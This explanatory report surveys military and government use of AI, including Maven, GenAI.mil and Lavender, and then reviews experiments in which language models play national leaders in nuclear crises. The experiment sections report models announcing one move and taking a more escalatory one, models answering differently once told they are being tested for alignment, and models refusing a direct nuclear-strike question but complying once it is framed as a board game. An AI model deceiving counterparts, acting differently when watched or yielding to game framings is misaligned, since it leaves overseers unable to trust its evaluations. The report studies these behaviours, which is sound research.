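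On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" and was not trying to strangle China, though it still insisted on a favourable balance of power in the region. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports his remarks and two November meetings between officers from the two countries, one on crisis communications and the other on dangerous encounters at sea. The two armed forces are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Progress has been slow, partly because American officials disagree among themselves. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

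## How governments use AI in decisions today

Diplomats are discussing which military decisions must stay with people, while armed forces already use AI to prepare many of those decisions. This military use is the most direct test of the claim that states will rely on AI even where they can't check it, although it covers only today's models.

### Four steps from drafting to action

Known uses differ in how much of a decision the AI makes.

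| Step | What the AI does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting and search | Writes or finds text for an official | GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for chatbots |
| Analysis | Sorts data and points out what matters | The Maven Smart System when it labels vehicles in satellite images |
| Recommendation | Proposes or ranks choices | Maven when it ranks weapons for a strike; Agent Network; Israel's Lavender; Dutch fraud scores |
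| Action | Acts without a human decision in the particular case | Some Russian and Ukrainian drones; guns that defend warships |

Militaries automated some decisions to fire before modern AI. Since 1980, the US Navy's Phalanx guns have been able to fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor might react too late. The guns follow fixed rules for a very narrow task, so engineers can test them thoroughly.

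The scale is only a rough guide to how much a government relies on a system, because an official who has no time to question the system's recommendation is in effect delegating the decision to it.

### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in August 2026. According to Executive Gov's *Pentagon Partners With OpenAI to Add ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, OpenAI expects staff to use ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising policy, drafting contract papers and preparing compliance checklists. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users liked it for memos and slides, but that some doubted it was a "military force multiplier".

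Reported user numbers for GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal, are large but inconsistent. In *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, says that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used the portal and that about 500,000 use generative AI almost every day. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) had already reported 1.5 million daily users in June. Two days after Mazol spoke, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported more weekly users than Mazol's total for everyone who had ever used the portal. At least one of these figures must be wrong or count something different.

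By Mazol's numbers, about one person in six is a regular user. Collins (2026) writes in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* that the Pentagon made use of the portal mandatory, so some of those who aren't regular users may have logged in because they had to.

Even using AI to draft documents can affect important decisions. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, describes officials using AI to write reports that Congress depends on to oversee the department. If nobody caught a mistake in one, it could mislead Congress. Staff have also used the department's AI portal to build more than 100,000 agents, which do jobs such as analysing images, so office work is already hard to separate from intelligence work.

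### Maven and the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System does much more of the work that goes into a decision. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because it had more footage than its analysts could watch. Google left the project in 2018 after its employees protested, and the software company Palantir took over as the main contractor.

*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that Maven gathers drone video, satellite images, radar data, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was feeding it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target. When a user picks one, Maven uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can then order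 the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

A language model lets users ask questions about documents in plain English, looks for patterns across thousands of detections and suggests courses of action. The model was Anthropic's Claude until the Pentagon began to remove it in 2026.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of an American targeting team of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* gives a total of 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

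These totals don't show how carefully anyone checked the targets. Twenty people on duty around the clock would provide 480 hours of work a day, or about 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* says the programme can now reach 5,000 targets a day, which would leave less than six minutes for each. The Pentagon hasn't published how many people reviewed the Iranian targets, and planners had probably prepared many of them before the war.

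On the first day of the campaign, a strike killed at least 175 people at a school next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard base, reportedly because the intelligence was out of date. Critics have blamed overreliance on AI for errors in the campaign, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. No public evidence shows that Maven caused this mistake, and armies made similar ones long before AI, but a faster system gives officers less time to notice that intelligence is out of date.

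The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, says the Pentagon reportedly used AI even to assess whether strikes were legal. A legal check protects civilians partly because it is independent. If the model that helped choose a target is also used to assess whether the strike is legal, and the lawyer mainly reads the model's answer, one piece of bad data could cause errors in both the choice of target and the legal review.

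Maven is also becoming harder to do without. By September it had more than 100,000 users. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says in Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that his office is adding logistics and budget data. The whole Marine Corps gained access in October. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that a Maven application has replaced the Marines' manual process for filing situation reports. Once people forget the manual process, commanders who distrust Maven will have little to fall back on.

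### The demonstrations due in July

Agent Network, one of Pete Hegseth's seven flagship projects, would expand AI's role in recommending military options. The Department of War's late-June press release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, are building Agent Network with the commands for Europe, the Pacific and Latin America. The department has not said which language models the project uses.

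The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders make every decision. The commanders would still be choosing from a list the agents had made. If the agents left out the option of waiting another day for better images, a hurried commander might not think of it.

Ender's Foundry is harder to place on the scale because its simulations affect how officers think but don't decide anything in the field. It is meant to produce AI-driven simulations that prepare American forces for enemies that use AI. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes the nearest public example, a Marine Corps University tournament running from December 2026 to April 2027. Players face an AI opponent in simulated battles involving drone swarms and carrier groups. The Marine Corps has not presented the tournament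 as part of Ender's Foundry.

Hegseth had set July 2026 as the deadline for the projects' first demonstrations. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say that the department missed the deadline and made no statement about the projects' status. The second claim is slightly overstated, since the department had announced Agent Network only weeks earlier and GenAI.mil was already in wide use. A third project, Swarm Forge, had a drone exercise scheduled for June, according to the Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*. But announcing a launch is different from demonstrating a project, and the full set of demonstrations most likely didn't happen on time, though some may have taken place in secret.

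Hegseth's order gave staff access to chatbots quickly, but it didn't produce a working network of battle-planning agents in six months. Kane and Chaudhry think adoption will stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices unless the department also builds up its staff, policies and infrastructure.

### The dispute over Claude

The Pentagon and Anthropic argued over who may set limits on military AI. Anthropic's Claude was the first leading model to run on classified networks, through a partnership with Palantir announced in November 2024. In early 2026, after the military had reportedly used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the two sides disagreed while renegotiating their contract. The Pentagon wanted permission for any lawful use, but Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

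Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets on their own, and that large-scale AI surveillance of Americans would threaten their privacy. The Pentagon said that it had no interest in either use, but that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. It also doubted that Claude would work when needed. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a conservative commentary, reports from the court record that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence.

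In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic sued under two different laws, with different results. In August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled one designation unlawful, finding that the government wanted to make an example of the company for criticising it. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

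Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the department considered necessary. The judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions", but held that the legal question depended on its actions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because Anthropic had enforced its restrictions openly, which she did not consider the kind of risk Congress meant. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Anthropic is considering a further appeal.

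The Pentagon's concern about reliability was reasonable, since a commander can't rely on a model that may refuse a lawful order during a battle. But without the supplier's veto, more depends on the Pentagon's own testing.

The dispute also showed how much the Pentagon already depended on AI. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, admitted that it had been relying on a single AI company and couldn't easily switch to another model. His solution was to add suppliers. SOFX's *Pentagon Signs AI Deals With Eight Tech Giants for Classified Military Networks* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for its classified networks. Adding suppliers makes the Pentagon less dependent on any one company but does little to reduce its dependence on AI.

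### What the Chinese army buys and doubts

China publishes much less about what its army has in service, so researchers study its purchases. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched more than 66,000 military purchase records from 2020 and found 343 contracts related to AI, few of them for command and control. Their CSET colleagues later found 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from 2023 and 2024. The two searches used different sources and methods, so comparing their counts doesn't give a growth rate.

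*China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), by Emelia Probasco, Sam Bresnick and Cole McFaul, reviews thousands of the Chinese army's requests for bids from 2023 and 2024. The army was asking for AI to combine sensor data, find targets and help commanders choose between plans, which is very close to what Maven does. Requests and contracts are evidence of what officers wanted and bought, respectively, but not of whether the systems worked.

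Developers have made bolder claims. Reuters reported in 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University said its system, based on a DeepSeek model, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours to do the same. No commander could review that many scenarios, so he would have to trust the system to choose which few to show him.

One reason for the Chinese army's interest in AI is concern about its own officers. For more than a decade, Chinese military writers have complained of the "five incapables", meaning that some officers can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make a decision, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so few of its officers have any combat experience. A system that suggests what to do would appeal to leaders who doubt their commanders, regardless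 of what the Pentagon was doing.

Chinese experts also see many problems with military AI. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Bresnick read 59 Chinese-language articles by defence specialists, who worried about poor data, weak networks, a lack of testing standards and whether the results could be trusted. Some feared that AI could make a crisis harder to control. *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, argued in 2025 that AI should assist commanders rather than replace them, partly because people must remain accountable.

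The laboratory work that goes furthest in handing decisions to AI comes from a college of China's National Defence University, where researchers in 2024 described an "AI commander" with full authority over simulated Chinese forces in computer wargames. They confined it to simulation because the Communist Party's rule that it "commands the gun" does not allow a machine to hold supreme command. Known Chinese uses are therefore similar to American ones, in that AI analyses and recommends while an officer formally decides.

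### Reliance under fire and at a tax office

Ukraine is the clearest case of an enemy forcing a state to delegate to AI. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot during the last part of the flight. Ukrainian engineers responded with software that takes over only the steering, guiding the drone to a target the pilot has already chosen. In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that this raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At those rates, an army that kept pilots in control to the end would need several times as many drones for the same result.

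Israeli intelligence officers described a much less careful reliance on AI to the journalist Yuval Abraham, who published their accounts in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said that early in the Gaza war, the army used a system called Lavender to rate how likely residents were to be militants, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers had checked a sample and found it right about 90% of the time. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked wrongly. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man.

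The Israeli army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of approved targets, and that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they came close to delegating the decision to Lavender, even though a person approved each strike. Hamas had no comparable AI. The pressure came from superiors who wanted more targets quickly.

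A Dutch case shows that officials can defer to a machine even without pressure from a rival country. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit applications for closer review. Amnesty International found, in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), that the model treated foreign nationality as a risk factor and that officials received no explanation for a high score. The wider scandal over false accusations of fraud harmed tens of thousands of parents and brought down the government in January 2021. The model was one of several causes, and harsh rules and hostile officials caused much of the harm.

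None of these systems advises a leader on whether to start a war or sign a treaty. The closest public example may be Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, who said in 2025 that he regularly asked ChatGPT and the French service Le Chat for a second opinion. His critics worried about security and his judgement, and his spokesman said he didn't share sensitive information. A leader can ignore such opinions, but nobody outside his office can tell how often he ignores them.

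### Who tests the systems?

The Pentagon has promised "rigorous testing" of Agent Network. Stanley says his office diligently tests its models, and his deputy for intelligence has praised the staff who evaluate them. When the department decided in March to make Maven a permanent programme, officials said the change would bring strict testing standards and clear responsibility for results, according to ArcaMax.

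Other decisions have made testing harder. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing from 94 staff to 46. Kane and Chaudhry note that the White House made assurance one of four pillars of its June 2026 memorandum but neither named an office to do the work nor funded it. They add that the Pentagon expanded its list of AI suppliers for classified networks without a matching increase in evaluators or lawyers.

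Training also lags behind deployment. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, quotes an official who says the army is fielding Maven so fast that it must hurry to teach people how it works. The planned course for operators lasts eight hours. That may be enough to learn the controls, but it leaves little time to practice spotting the system's mistakes.

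Kane and Chaudhry illustrate the risk with a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85% of short factual questions. The results are weak evidence of how often Maven errs, because the models tested are now old and had to answer from memory, while Maven's model can look things up in the documents it receives. But the Pentagon hasn't published an error rate for Maven, so outsiders have no better evidence.

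### Is a rival the reason?

American officials often give competition as their reason for adopting AI. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would help forces "detect, deter, and dominate" their adversaries, according to GovCon Wire. Stanley responded to calls for slower development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* argues that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. China's rise also shaped the American effort to make AI central to its military, according to The Wire China's *Katrina Manson on How AI is Changing the Nature of War* (2026).

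The same officials give many other reasons. The problems CSIS lists for Maven are too few analysts, data in incompatible formats and slow links between finding a target and striking it, all of which would exist even if China had no AI. In testimony to Congress in May, Stanley (2026) pointed to the private money the department could use, since AI companies had raised more than $120 billion in 2025.

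Cost and staffing also influence how governments use AI. The Pentagon's civilian workforce shrank by about 10.7%, or nearly 83,000 people, during the government's efficiency drive, according to an official audit summarised by the Naval Postgraduate School (2026). Offices that lost staff may use chatbots simply to get their reports out. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, reports that officials credit AI with greater efficiency, though it is unclear whether the work is any good.

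Rivalry therefore explains the funding and deadlines for AI better than it explains how analysts use it day to day. This weakens the argument that competition makes states rely on AI, but it strengthens the prediction that they will, because they also have other reasons to use it. Even if a treaty ended the race with China, the Pentagon would still have more video than its staff could watch.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

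Governments have been most willing to accept limits on AI where a mistake would be worst. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It was the first time China had made such a pledge with the United States.

The Lima pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the information behind it. A president could still order a nuclear strike on the basis of an AI warning that an attack was almost certainly under way. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France had gone further, promising to keep people in control of every action critical to informing a decision on nuclear use, as well as to carrying it out. A month before the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said that AI would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions.

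In late 2024 Congress also made it American policy that AI must not weaken the principle that people have to take deliberate action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. Russia, which inherited Perimeter from the Soviet Union, has not joined the American and Chinese pledge.

By the end of 2026 the Lima statement was still a political promise, with no inspections and no agreed definition of human control. The wider understanding on military AI that Scott Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit is no more binding. The United States and China have also been reluctant to sign broader rules, and neither joined the 35 countries that endorsed principles for military AI at a conference in Spain in February 2026.

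The promise is easy to keep at present. Both countries have submarines that could retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither needs a machine to launch its weapons. The promise would be harder to keep if a government feared that a rival's AI could find its submarines and therefore planned to launch on warning.

### What outsiders can't see

Governments keep the most important cases secret. At a May hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), Senator Elissa Slotkin mentioned a classified briefing on the AI race and said such matters are hard to discuss in public. The Pentagon declined to give examples when Breaking Defense asked what Maven's users had produced during the Iran war. A government that let AI guide its plans for a crisis would have good reason to hide it, because a rival could exploit the model's tendencies.

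Much of the public information about how governments use AI comes from people with a financial interest in promoting it. CSIS based its account of Maven partly on Palantir's own documents, and the claim that Maven's users have doubled every six months for more than two years comes from Palantir. Chinese laboratories likewise compete for grants and contracts. Critics can also overstate how much a machine decides, since an automated killing attracts more attention than a mistake by a tired analyst using an old map.

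The hardest thing to observe is whether people who use a system also rely on it. During the Iran war, Maven's daily use reached about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models process. But an agent that summarises every incoming report uses tokens whether or not anyone reads the summaries. Approval rates would be more informative but still ambiguous. If officers accept 98 of every 100 recommendations, the system may be right that often, or the officers may have stopped checking.

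A government could test whether officers catch an AI system's targeting errors by planting false targets in an exercise. If evaluators hid 50 among 1,000 real ones and officers caught 45, their review would be useful. If they caught only five, the army would be delegating the decisions to the AI, even if it publicly claimed otherwise. Neither the United States nor China has published the results of such a test.

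## Experiments that put AI models in the role of national leaders

Researchers can give an AI model an invented crisis and record every choice it makes, which outsiders can't do when the same kind of model advises a government in a secret crisis. These experiments are relevant mainly to the claim that AI would improve strategic decisions.

### A nuclear crisis between two models

In the most detailed experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each pair of models met six times and each model also played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state loosely resembled the United States around 1960, with better technology and more warheads, and the other resembled the Soviet Union, with a much larger army.

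On each turn, both models assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Neither saw the other's choice until both had committed. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a value, from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only the descriptions.

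The side that took the higher-valued action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15% chance of an accident that made them more extreme. Only the side that took the action knew it was an accident.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side chose limited nuclear use or something higher on the ladder. Payne counts all 20 as tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher steps are only threats to strike cities, so nuclear weapons may have gone off in somewhat fewer games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action that an accident then escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing badly.

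Payne's rules explain some of this. A state that acted more mildly than its rival lost ground, and the rules did not reward a settlement. They counted mutual destruction only when both states launched all-out attacks on the same turn, so a state could destroy its rival's cities and win. James Fearon's argument that nuclear weapons protect weak states depends on those states being able to retaliate after such an attack.

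The rules can't explain why the models differed, though. In one scenario about the loyalty of allies, a game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

### Bluffs, forecasts and deadlines

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
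|---|---|---|---|
| Games in which it chose limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Actions that matched its announcement | 72% | 75% | 50% |
| Average error in forecasting the rival (ladder points) | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

The wins exclude games between copies of the same model.

Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its milder moves. In the middle of the escalation ladder, between a nuclear test and limited nuclear use, 70% of its moves went further than it had announced. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it, and Claude's written reasoning often fits that reading. But as Payne acknowledges, a model's written reasons don't always reveal what produced its choice.

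The forecasts may have been less accurate than they look. Payne counts a forecast as accurate if it fell within 50 points of the rival's action, and 66% of Claude's did. At the bottom of the ladder, 50 points cover everything from a diplomatic protest to a border incursion. Near the top, neighbouring steps are at least 50 points apart and usually 100 or more, so the same standard is much stricter.

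Some forecasts would have badly misled a president who relied on them at a decisive moment. On the last turn of one game, which decided the outcome, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out, and predicted an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into full nuclear war.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most when a game had a deadline. In the four games without one, its most extreme action was typically to move nuclear weapons forward, and it lost all four. In the eight games with a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening cities, and it won six. If those six wins had been distributed at random among the 12 games, the chance of all six falling in games with a deadline would have been about 3%.

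The deadline may not be the cause, because those games also used different scenarios. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated would face annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action". Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough across scenarios to suggest that time pressure mattered. Running each scenario both with and without a deadline would separate the two effects. Whatever the cause, testers who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought GPT-5.2 was very cautious.

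Payne's game had no human players. He compares the models' behavior with history and theories of strategy, so his results can't show whether people would have used fewer nuclear weapons under the same rules.

### The war game that began the debate

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the study that made people worry about AI and escalation. In each game, one model ran all eight simulated nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, including trade agreements, cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The games began in peace, after an invasion or after a cyberattack, and each model played ten games from each of these starting points.

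The experiment tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama-2-Chat, plus a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. A nation scored −2 for an action that reduced tension, 0 for an ordinary action, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack.

This scoring combines the number of actions with their severity, so 15 acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. In the scenario that started peacefully, GPT-4 was plainly less dangerous than Llama-2-Chat but had a higher average score, 9.8 compared with 4.4. GPT-4 committed no violent acts. Llama-2-Chat attacked other nations and occasionally used nuclear weapons, but it scored lower because it took far fewer actions overall.

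All the models escalated at first, and none reduced tension significantly over the two weeks. GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26 in the scenario that began peacefully, and scores in individual games sometimes rose by more than half in one turn. All the models built up their armed forces. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of actions by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat and 7% of those by the raw version of GPT-4. The standard version of GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. Safety training therefore seems to make a large difference, though the researchers couldn't compare versions of GPT-4 that differed only in that training.

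In Payne's games, models again escalated suddenly and differed widely, but their ranking changed. Claude 2 was among the most peaceful models in 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4 reached the nuclear steps in more of Payne's games than either of its rivals. The two games are too different to show that Claude became more aggressive, but they suggest that a government shouldn't assume a new model will act like its predecessor.

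*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) is a reply to Rivera and colleagues. In its experiments, simple measures that users can take reduced unwanted escalation. It also argues that escalation is sometimes desirable. In Payne's open-ended games, for example, GPT-5.2's opponents learned that they could pressure it without much risk, so a low escalation score does not necessarily indicate good judgement.

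### People in the same crisis

Rivera and colleagues had no human players either, but Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine* and divided them into 48 teams. In the fictional crisis, Chinese militia vessels crowded an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The teams advised the president on when to fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second round, the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response.

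GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated a whole team's discussion of the same crisis. The researchers compared how often people and models chose each of 21 actions. They also measured aggressiveness as the number of aggressive actions minus the number of calming ones.

GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only 10 and 9, respectively. Only some of the differences were towards more aggressive choices. In the first round, every model was more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon handle targeting.

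Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 more likely to fire at the Chinese vessels, even though those priorities were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Describing every member of a team as a pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to any model. The simulated advisers also agreed with one another far more than real ones do, even when the researchers told them to argue.

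Payne's results suggest that newer models still don't take on a character easily. He described one leader as cautious and the other as an unpredictable risk-taker, but each model kept much the same style whichever leader it played. However, the models formed distinct and often accurate views of their opponents, which the earlier models seemed unable to do.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) also compared newer models with human players, although these were students. It used four exercises from American university courses, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. Each group of students had played a country or organisation, choosing one economic, one security and one political action per round. Six models then received the same reading material and options.

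In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students between 25% and 54% of the time, and Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched them most often. In the second round, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each decision had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. The models and the students all chose more severe actions in the second round, and the increase in severity was largest for Gemini and Claude.

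A model can disagree with people without being wrong, as Solopova and colleagues point out. Lamparth and colleagues designed their crisis to have no best answer, and real experts often disagree with each other. A model that always gave the same advice as the experts would only give it faster.

### Asking the same question again

An adviser should answer the same question consistently, but current models often don't. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and had eight models recommend what a state should do. They varied the state and some of the wording, and gave each model every version five times with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers. An earlier benchmark, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), measured models' diplomatic preferences more generally.

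In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose among doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in at least one answer and a non-nuclear option in another, so an officer who wanted support for a nuclear threat could often get it by asking again.

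The multiple-choice format isn't the only cause of inconsistent answers. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024), Shrivastava and colleagues let five models answer in their own words, and all five gave recommendations that differed in substance. Consistent models aren't necessarily restrained. In Jensen and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation but also recommended using nuclear weapons most often.

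Even Gemini did so in only 1.9% of its answers, which seems hard to reconcile with Payne's games. Part of the gap arises because Payne's results count games instead of decisions. A typical game had about 31 decisions, and if each carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. The rest may come from Payne's rules, or from each side reacting to the other's last move. Jensen and colleagues asked single questions, so no crisis could build up. Nuclear threats were much more common in their study, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

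The advice also varied by state, with the models recommending a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The gap could reflect a bias in the models or real differences in the countries' policies, and the study doesn't show which. Adding sentences that stressed danger to the state's survival and the possibility of a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about eight percentage points.

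In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent placed models in the last of ten rounds of an escalating dispute and changed only the language of the prompt. Jensen and colleagues report that some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. Two allied governments using the same model in different languages could therefore get different advice about the same crisis.

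*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which describes a bargaining game about Greenland played by eight models, warns that a government using one company's models for all its advice would be relying on a single outlook on world politics. Asking several models might reveal disagreements that asking one model five times would not.

### Models that can tell they are playing

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is in a game. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested how much this recognition matters by asking 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to imagine leading a country and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the prompts began by telling the model that it was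 being tested for alignment with human values.

That sentence cut the average score from about 21 to 7, and all 20 models became less willing to fight. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 27 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect on 12 with it. This ranking changed mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the weight they gave to civilian deaths.

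These results make peaceful answers in a safety test weak evidence of how a model would advise a general staff. They might also suggest that war games understate the danger, if models behave better in them than in real use. They don't show that the models were deceiving anyone, since he told them what he was testing.

However, a game can also make models less restrained. Touchent found that several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but took part once the same decision became a move in a board game. A model that knows it is playing may therefore be more or less restrained than usual, depending on what kind of game it thinks it is in. Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences. The models still escalated, but this is only partly reassuring because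 today's models are much better at spotting a test.

Critics also object that nobody dies in a simulation. That applies equally to the experts in Lamparth and colleagues' study, so comparing people with models under the same conditions is still fair. A language model would also learn about a real war through text, but it would get thousands of contradictory reports instead of a neat briefing, and a deployed model would have tools and instructions that these experiments leave out. Some researchers don't claim that models behave like leaders. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), for example, uses models to explore theories of conflict.

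### From playing a president to advising one

A president must choose one action, but a good adviser can set out several, explain what might go wrong and ask for more information. Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a small sample of questions. In 14 of 24 answers about arms control, the models did so and proposed cooperating on certain conditions. A test that offers only "cooperate" or "do not cooperate" would leave out the most useful part of that advice.

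Experiments with models as leaders are still relevant to models used as advisers, because a model that tends to choose threats when it plays a president will probably rank threats highly among the options when it advises one. But these experiments can't measure how much of that advice a human leader would reject.

To measure the quality of advice, researchers would have to compare leaders who had an AI adviser with similar leaders who did not. They could assign the adviser at random, give both groups the same briefing and the same amount of time, and let a live opponent respond. Judges who didn't know which group had the adviser would then assess the results. They would need to score a state's gains separately from the risks it took, because reckless advice can succeed by luck.

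Such a test would need roughly 1,600 games in each group to reliably detect an adviser that raised a state's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, as in the example of the 20 contests. Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams in all. Models can play thousands of games cheaply, but the leaders in this test would have to be people. Researchers couldn't fairly use famous historical crises instead, because the models' training data includes how those crises ended.

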